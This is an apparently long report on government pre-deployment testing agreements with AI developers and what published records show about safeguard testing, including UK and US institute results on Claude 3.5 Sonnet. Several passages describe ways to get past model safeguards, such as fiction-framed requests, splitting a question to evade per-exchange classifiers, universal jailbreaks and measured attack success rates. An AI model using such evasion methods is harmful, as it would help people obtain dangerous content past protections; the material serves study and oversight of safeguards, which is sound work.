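# Government pre-deployment testing agreements and what they reveal about AI developers' safeguards

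## The government testers, the agreements and the basic terms

Companies that build the most capable AI models often let government specialists examine a new model before its public release. They do this under voluntary testing agreements, which give a government institute access to a model for evaluation and research before or after release. The two main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff mostly study how people could misuse a model, for instance to break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus. They sometimes also attack the protections that the developer has built around the model.

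### Two institutes, no licences

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The launch made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute was initially part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers never gave the institute a say over releases. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), described it as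 "not a regulator" and stated that it did not intend to declare any system safe.

Britain is still debating whether the institute should have more power. In November 2024 *Our First Year*, by the institute's leaders Ilott and Leung, reported that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. Two years later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. By then the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, as Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, saying that Britain might lose access to foreign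 technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The clause and his rejection are just about compatible, since a power to inspect companies would not require every developer to submit every model for testing.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Washington announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the same Bletchley summit (IET, *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI on 3 June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a move from safety towards "secure innovation". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the institute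 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the published record predates that change and uses the name CAISI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including Chinese ones. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the center's senior officials would soon answer to White House officials instead of the Commerce Department, so control of the center may be shifting.

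CAISI cannot license models either. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days with certain advanced models before other trusted partners receive them. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers still sign these voluntary agreements knowing that the government has other ways to put pressure on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, mentions in passing that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

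### Who has signed

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reached the first US agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. In June 2026 the White House was urging Meta, the owner of Facebook, to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Herald Corp, drawing on the New York Times, described Meta as the only major US developer outside the arrangement.

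The British list is less tidy because testing began before many of the published agreements. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all worked with it on tests. The agreements that followed are often broad memoranda between a company and the government that cover the institute among other subjects. Anthropic's agreement of February 2025, for example, is mainly about public services and economic growth. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), confirms that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with UK AISI. Microsoft announced its British and American partnerships together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

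| Date | Developer | Government side | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | US institute | Testing and research agreements, later renegotiated |
| 14 February 2025 | Anthropic | UK government | General agreement; work with UK AISI continues |
| During 2025 | OpenAI, Cohere | UK government | Memoranda that include work with UK AISI |
| Late 2025 | Google DeepMind | UK AISI | Research partnership |
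| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | Testing and research agreements |
| 5 May 2026 | Microsoft | UK AISI | Partnership on capability and safeguard evaluation |

The published description of Microsoft's arrangement with the UK's AI Security Institute is unusual because it explicitly mentions safeguards. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* commits the two sides to improving methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and "the effectiveness of safeguards used to address them".

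### Safeguards, layer by layer

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model or to stop the model itself from doing harm. One example is a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make the nerve agent sarin. Commercial systems usually combine several safeguards that work in quite different ways.

Refusal training is the innermost layer of safeguards. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on examples of good and bad behaviour and rewards it for refusing harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model keeps its tendency to refuse wherever it runs. Because that tendency is learned, a request in an unfamiliar form may not trigger a refusal.

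A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. A classic example is to ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches his apprentice to make sarin, with every step correct. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so the same template that gets instructions for a nerve agent also gets them for a virus or malware. Universal jailbreaks are much more serious because making a weapon takes answers to dozens of questions, and someone who needs a new trick for each one may well give up.

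Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which were either never trained to refuse harmful requests or later trained to stop refusing them. If a user directly asks for a sarin recipe, a helpful-only model tries to provide one.

The next layer consists of classifiers, separate models that check users' messages and the main model's answers and flag or block what looks harmful. An input classifier checks the message before the main model answers, and might stop the chemist's scene because it contains a request for a synthesis route, even though it is framed as fiction. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. This helps when the request looked innocent or was written in code, because a harmful answer still has to contain usable chemistry. The developer sets a threshold for each classifier, and lowering it catches more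 harmful content but also blocks more legitimate users, such as toxicology students.

Account monitoring looks at behaviour over time. A user can split the sarin question into twenty harmless-looking pieces and spread them over a month. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will not detect this, but software or a human reviewer checking the account's history might. The developer can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. This layer often acts only after the model has answered, and a banned user can try to come back under another name.

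Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that is part of the model. Classifiers, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply once the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer can switch off the classifiers for testers by changing a setting, but it has to supply a different model to remove the refusals. UK AISI therefore asked for both kinds of access in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

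### What a test can measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example with hard questions on growing viruses and expert-written marking schemes. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the model's protections withstand attempts to get past them, for example by having a team spend two weeks looking for jailbreaks. Testers often run capability evaluations on a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a protected model's low virology score could mean either that it lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards blocked the answers.

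Suppose a tester asks two versions of a model the same 100 questions about nerve agents. The helpful-only version answers 70 correctly, which measures the model's capability. The version on sale answers 4 correctly and refuses the rest, so that is what a person gets by simply asking. The tester then attacks the version on sale for a week, finds a universal jailbreak and gets 65 correct answers. That last score shows that the safeguards hold up poorly under attack.

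If the institute publishes only the 70, readers learn how much harm the model could do without safeguards, but not whether the safeguards prevent it. The released model's safeguards might withstand attack for months or fail in an afternoon, and the figure would be the same. A large share of government testing is of this kind. NIST states in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means that a long list of completed evaluations may contain very little about how well safeguards work, since only tests of the protected system can measure that.

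Capability and safeguard evaluations overlap in one case. A tester without a helpful-only version of a model may have to break the safeguards to reach the underlying capability, and UK AISI lists this among its methods for drawing out what a model can do. The capability evaluation then also produces evidence about the safeguards, provided that someone records it.

Some tests collect evidence about both capability and restraint. One is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models got about half the questions right, and that they answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. The second result is weak evidence of a failed safeguard, because the questions are deliberately ambiguous and many have legitimate uses.

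One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a failed search proves only that this team did not find one with the time and access it had. That time is often short. UK AISI describes three tiers of testing: quick automated checks that take a few days, a standard round with some manual work that takes one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments, with full expert attack teams, which can take several weeks. Determined criminals have no release date to meet. The institute's founding paper warned in 2023 that evaluations may be unable to "assure that safeguards are effective".

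Test results also depend on which version of the system the testers had. Classifiers may still be unfinished before a release, and UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar to the one the developer will ship. A proxy can be a fair guide to the final model's capabilities, but it is a poor guide to filters that the developer is still adjusting shortly before launch.

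### Who learns of a finding

The three possible audiences for a finding from one of these tests receive different versions of it. The developer can get the most specific version, including the wording of an attack, because it has to fix the vulnerability. When the AI Security Institute announced its joint work with CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, it noted that both companies had supplied non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, and that the collaboration served to find and fix vulnerabilities.

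The second audience is government officials, who want to know how close models are to helping with a weapon or a serious cyber-attack, and whether to step in. They care less about the details of an individual filter than about the overall level of danger. In the US, evaluators from several agencies can take part and share findings through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

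The public is the last to see test results, if it sees them at all. Ilott and Leung wrote that UK AISI cannot release all its results, since they often contain sensitive material, and that its tests are not "government safety certificates". In the US, the Congressional Research Service found that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. A tester can therefore find a serious jailbreak, the developer can fix it and ministers can hear about it without anything being published. A lack of published findings could mean that the safeguards were strong, that they were weak but testers caught the problems in time, or that nobody tested them.

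Outsiders care about the little information that reaches them because they have few other sources. Developers keep most details of how they train and protect their models secret, for some good reasons. A published description of a filter helps anyone who wants to evade it, and a training recipe is worth money to a rival. But the secrecy means that customers, legislators and independent researchers have to rely on the company's word. The British government complained in 2023 that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, where no outside party could verify the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select.

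The Federation's "entirely" is an overstatement, given how many models the two institutes have tested. UK AISI reasonably argues that it is independent because it has no commercial stake in the result and chooses which risks to examine. But the developer still decides whether to take part, and most of what the institutes learn stays with the developer and the government, so the Federation's description is close to accurate for a member of the public trying to judge a safeguard.

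## Official announcements: what the agreements say developers hand over

Neither the US government nor any developer appears to have published the text of an American testing agreement, and no freedom-of-information release seems to contain one. The British government has published its general memoranda with companies such as Anthropic, but they record broad intentions to cooperate and don't list what a developer supplies to UK AISI. Outsiders therefore know the terms mainly from press statements.

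A press statement leaves out most of what a reader would want to know about the contract, such as how long the tester has the model, whether the tester also gets the classifiers, and who decides what the tester may publish. The contracts might also disappoint. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two American agreements as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have walked away.

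### Two American statements

The US institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The two statements are short enough to compare almost line by line.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
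| Research | Evaluating capabilities and safety risks, and "methods to mitigate those risks" | Assessing capabilities and advancing AI security |
| Benefit to the developer | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" |
| Safeguards on the models supplied | No mention | Frequently reduced or removed |
| Others involved | The UK institute | Evaluators from across the US government, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce |
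| Classified testing | No mention | Supported |

The word "safeguards" does not appear in the 2024 statement, but two of its items, research on reducing risks and feedback on safety improvements, would cover safeguards such as filters and refusal training. The institute was describing its own plans, however, and the statement does not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over a safeguard for testing or to act on the feedback.

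The May 2026 statement mentions safeguards once, in a sentence about developers removing them. The word "frequently" in that sentence leaves open whether CAISI also receives the version on sale. The stated aims are to give government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". A safeguard evaluation could fit under "voluntary product improvements", but the statement does not say so. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations but did not say how many were run with safeguards and how many without.

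The renegotiation of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements is even harder to assess. NIST said the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say which clauses had changed. The 2026 text does not mention the UK institute, which was a named partner in 2024. The joint work may have ended, or the omission may just be an oversight.

CAISI's practice has differed from the official wording before. In September 2025, between the two statements, NIST (2025) credited research by CAISI and UK AISI with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI was helping to repair safeguards after the administration had dropped "safety" from the center's name. The sparse wording of May 2026 is therefore weak evidence that such work stopped.

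Of the two governments, the British one has committed itself more clearly in public to testing safeguards. Its Microsoft partnership explicitly covers their effectiveness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of specialists in attacking AI systems who work with developers to "strengthen the safeguards of top AI systems", both to inform governments about the risks and to help developers with their security. Because of this clearer commitment, Britain's later loss of access matters more to anyone interested in safeguards.

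### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a route for government access separate from CAISI's agreements. Section 3 of his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave them 60 days. Under the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, officials would measure models' advanced hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and set a threshold. A model above it would be a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask the government whether a model in development qualified, and could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

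All of this concerns only a model's cybersecurity capabilities. Section 3 doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, or the developer's safeguards. It does protect the developer, since officials must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property while they hold a model. A developer could complete the whole process with a helpful-only model, and the government would learn how well the model hacks without testing any of the developer's filters.

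The order does not name CAISI either, though CAISI is the American body with experience of attacking safeguards alongside developers. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The Congressional Research Service warned companies that taking part could expose them to more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Officials could learn a good deal about safeguards from red-teaming results, which describe the weaknesses a company found by attacking its own system, but the order does not oblige companies to provide them.

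The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement in which NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, argued that nobody outside the agency has the standing to catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, since they have the staff and secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She conceded that independent assessment would take extra time and money. Her proposal would make the benchmarks more reliable, but outsiders would still see none of the results, and the benchmarks would still measure only capability.

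### The hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public, and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. That took about ninety minutes, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement in a later lawsuit.

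The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials to believe somebody had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. As far as Anthropic could tell, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Such requests are hard for any safeguard to handle, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

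Anthropic also said in the statement that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The total covers all the testers, so the time either government spent can't be worked out from it. The company had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers that evening, but it conceded that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Its strategy was to make attacks narrow or expensive, watch for successful ones and shut them down, and it was keeping customer data for 30 days for that purpose.

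The government's public account was much vaguer. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant the safeguards, but the word is too broad to tell.

The Commerce Department ended the hold in two stages. It first let a select group of organisations, whose names it kept secret, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique, which Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 per cent of cases and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards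 and found them "extraordinarily strong".

That is an unusually direct government verdict on a developer's safeguards, but the public learned of it from the developer. It came without a method or a count of attempts, and the 99 per cent figure covers only one of the many techniques an attacker might try. The praise for the old safeguards is also puzzling, because the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had just pulled both models from the market over a hole in them. The officials who sent the letter may not have asked their own testers, or the testers may have reached their view only afterwards. Either way, outsiders can't tell how much weight the government gives a good CAISI result when it decides whether to step in.

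After the episode, Anthropic proposed wider early access for government evaluators, more information sharing and joint research, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Other developers also worked more closely with the government that summer. OpenAI limited new models to partners that the government had vetted, and officials worked closely with the company before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). These steps were formally voluntary, but OpenAI and Google had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

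### The framework nobody may read

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but declined to describe its contents or name the companies that had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which many people in Washington had expected to read. The official said the government had no duty to "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified.

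The next day officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Some of what they heard reached the press within hours. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported these terms, on the word of people briefed on the meetings:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either "state of the art" or "national security risk".
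- Models whose weights are public fall outside it.
- During the review only a limited number of government employees may use the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

Officials also encouraged the companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This is the most important reported term for safeguards, because a near-final model is likely to come with near-final refusal training, and perhaps with its classifiers too. The government would then at least have a model close to the one being released. But the order's purpose is to measure hacking ability, and testers doing that want the safeguards off. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests as assessments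 of offensive capability, and none of the reported terms covers a test of the safeguards.

Another drawback of the framework is that it exempts open models, which have the weakest protection. Refusal training is the only usual safeguard that still works on them, and users can train it away. The drafters may have reasoned that a government can't control a model after publication, and according to Axios the text includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after release. But the framework could still have included a review before publication.

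### Asking for it in court

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of American politics had signed a letter urging the White House to publish the framework. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan campaign group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis.

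The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, replied that it would need more than 20 days. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste it into an email. The other two agencies, the Treasury and a bureau of the Commerce Department, had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September, according to El-Mallawany, who filed them. The group sued that day. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out the group's case.

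The suit produced 132 pages within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly all of them. The group passed the file to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who learned little more from it than the names of two White House officials who had taken part in the discussions. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reproduces some of the pages. The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the government refused to release anything further, despite that agreement.

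With its refusal, the government provided an index of the 30 records, 60 pages in all, that it was withholding. The index is more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which shows that the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Seven pages leaves little room for a testing protocol, so any detailed rules for the tests are probably in the classified benchmarks, if they exist at all.

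Another 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails. They name the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already deciding who could use new models while it was still writing the rules. The last is dated 17 September. The government also explained that it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. These lists are a rare official example of something developers hand over besides models, and no announcement about the agreements mentions them.

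The government has also changed its grounds for refusal. In August the official treated the framework as unclassified. In October the government invoked the exemption for classified national security information and argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It may have classified the document in between, which the rules sometimes allow. It also cited the confidentiality of company information, a 2015 law on sharing data about cyber threats, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these arguments.

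### American testers first

The narrowing of access became public in September, when Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to UK AISI. The company's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. On 24 September Politico reported that the cyber director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

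A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the companies are American, and the government wants to be sure that American systems are secure before anyone shares the models with partners. The second reason makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because whoever has it first can find weaknesses first, and a government would rather patch its own networks before others get the model. It's harder to see why the British institute should wait, since it tests models and doesn't distribute them. The model could leak from the institute, but it could also leak from the American companies that already had Mythos 5.1.

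The official also described having the US government review models first as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That fits the June order, under which the government sees a model before "other trusted partners" do. It fits less well with Fable 5, whose safeguards UK AISI attacked in the weeks before the June launch, unless the US had already reviewed that model without announcing it. The framework does not seem to settle the matter, since people briefed on it could not tell Axios in August whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

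The companies themselves gave almost no reasons. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The British government had few ways to insist on access, and the business secretary's fear of losing access to foreign technology looks reasonable in light of the episode. It is unclear whether the institute later received the model or whether the American request still stands.

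The order of testing matters for judging safeguards. UK AISI's deepest assessments take several weeks. If US testers use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model soon afterwards, UK AISI may have only a few days for quick automated checks, or may start only after release. Its tests could still find jailbreaks for developers to fix, but customers would already be using the model.

### The September accord

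The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, adds outside auditors, whom the companies hire. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Meta was still outside the testing agreements in the summer. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors must check. Auditors of internal controls usually check whether a company follows its own procedures and may never try to jailbreak a model. They will also depend on the companies for their fees, unlike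 the staff of CAISI or UK AISI.

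## Joint technical reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

The two institutes have together published only two long reports on models from companies that signed testing agreements, both at the end of 2024, when CAISI was still called US AISI. The first covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second covers OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI replaced both models long ago, so the scores don't describe today's safeguards. The reports are still the fullest government tests of named models published under the agreements. The Claude report also contains a safeguard evaluation with methods and numbers, which the public rarely gets to see.

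### How the institutes tested Claude

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 under the same name as its June version, so the testers called the two "new" and "old". According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary dated 19 November, staff at both institutes had access to the new Sonnet for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before its release.

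The full report by US AISI and UK AISI is 47 pages long and covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried the tests on practice tasks, read the results by hand for anything that might be holding the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full set.

Most of the pages are about capability. Both institutes gave the model hacking puzzles in which it had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. They counted a puzzle as solved if the model solved it at least once in ten attempts, because an attacker can easily see whether a break-in has worked and try again. On US AISI's 40 public puzzles, the new Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent, slightly fewer than the best comparison model (35 per cent). On UK AISI's own collection, it solved 90 per cent of the easiest puzzles, compared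 with 82 per cent for the old Sonnet, and 36 per cent of those at cybersecurity apprentice level, compared with 29 per cent. The new Sonnet was somewhat better at hacking than the old one, but still weak.

The eight-page safeguard section covers both institutes' tests of how consistently the model refused malicious requests when someone tried to get around its refusals. They did not assess measures outside the AI system, such as account bans. According to the official summary, US AISI tested the "built-in version of the safeguards", which suggests that the testers faced mainly the model's refusal training, without the further layers a company can add on its servers.

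### UK AISI's requests and attacks

UK AISI used four sets of prompts:

- **HarmBench** is a public collection of harmful requests. UK AISI took the ones on illegal activities, on cybercrime, and on chemical and biological weapons and drugs.
- **Criminal Activity** is a private set of 115 chat requests that UK AISI wrote with suggestions from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. They ask the model to help directly with a crime, which goes further than asking for information that a criminal might find useful. UK AISI used the requests on suicide, self-harm and harm to others, on fraud and identity theft, and on illegal buying and selling.
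- **AgentHarm**, which UK AISI built with the company Gray Swan AI, gives the model a malicious job that it can finish only by using several software tools in turn. The tools are imitations, such as a fake web search, so the model can't do real damage. This also makes the jobs easier than real ones.
- **GPQA** is a set of very hard but harmless questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. A prompt that buries a request under strange instructions may get a nonsensical reply, which a tester who counts only refusals would record as a successful jailbreak. UK AISI therefore applied its jailbreak to the harmless GPQA questions and checked whether the model still got as many right.

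Its main attack, Known Attack #1, was a prompt that its staff had developed earlier against the old Sonnet, using a publicly known strategy. They used a basic template for the AgentHarm tasks and also tried two other public methods, Known Attack #2 and Known Attack #3, with little or no modification. They did not tune any of these attacks on the new Sonnet. A real attacker would adjust a prompt until it worked on the target model, so the success rates are better read as a minimum.

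A language model judged whether each answer complied with the request. From these judgements, UK AISI reported the average share of requests that got a compliant answer on a single try and the share that got at least one in several tries. For most combinations of model, request set and attack, staff checked at least 80 of the answers marked compliant. They agreed with the judge more than 95 per cent of the time, or more than 90 per cent for Known Attack #1 on the new Sonnet. Because one false "compliant" in five tries is enough to count a request as broken, they also read at least one answer for every request that the judge had marked as broken.

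| Attack and request set | Tries | Old Sonnet | New Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Attack #1, HarmBench | 1 | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Known Attack #1, Criminal Activity | 1 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Known Attack #2, HarmBench | 1 | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Known Attack #2, HarmBench | 5 | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Known Attack #3, a different set of requests | 20 | 53% | 19% |

UK AISI had fitted Known Attack #1 to the old Sonnet, and it warned that a weaker result on the new model might only mean that the attack had transferred badly. Some of the drop of 20 points or more may still reflect progress by Anthropic. Known Attack #2 worked better on the new model. Known Attack #3 worked much less well, and the answers it extracted from the new Sonnet were far shorter and less helpful, though UK AISI called these results exploratory. It's hard to tell from these figures whether the upgrade made the safeguards stronger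 overall.

When UK AISI allowed five tries with Known Attack #1, the new Sonnet complied with 97.8 per cent of the HarmBench requests and 85.3 per cent of the crime requests. The jailbreak did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on GPQA questions, which was 60.6 per cent without it and 60.1 per cent with it.

The safeguards performed just as poorly in the agent tests. The new Sonnet complied with 12.9 per cent of the AgentHarm tasks without a jailbreak and 84.4 per cent with the template. UK AISI also gave each attempt a harm score, which measures how far the agent got, so both refusals and mistakes lower it. The average score rose from 5.8 to 70.6 per cent. Staff who read the transcripts found that the model often failed to look up web pages, or made excuses for a tool's error when it could have tried another approach. Some of the gap between 70.6 and 100 per cent is therefore due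 to the model's limited ability, and would presumably close with a more capable model.

### One try and five tries

If every HarmBench request had the same 77.8 per cent chance of succeeding on each try, and the tries were independent, a request would fail five times in a row with probability 0.222⁵, or about 0.0005. About 99.9 per cent of requests would therefore succeed at least once in five tries. For the crime requests, which have a single-try failure rate of 0.282, the probability of five failures would be 0.282⁵, or about 0.0018, so about 99.8 per cent would succeed at least once.

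UK AISI got a compliant answer within five tries to 97.8 per cent of the HarmBench requests and 85.3 per cent of the crime requests. The HarmBench figure is close to the one expected if all the requests had been equally easy to break, but the crime figure is much lower. In that case, the model would have withheld a compliant answer on all five tries for fewer than 2 in 1,000 crime requests, but it did so for almost 15 in 100. The crime requests must therefore have differed a good deal in difficulty.

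A crude model with two groups of crime requests reproduces both the one-try and five-try success rates. If the attack never works on 14.7 per cent of requests and works 84 per cent of the time on the rest, the average success rate for one try is 0.853 × 0.84, or about 72 per cent. After five tries, the attack has succeeded on practically every vulnerable request, and the total is 85.3 per cent. Real requests probably vary more smoothly, but the model suggests that for a minority of requests the safeguards did more than make the attacker try again.

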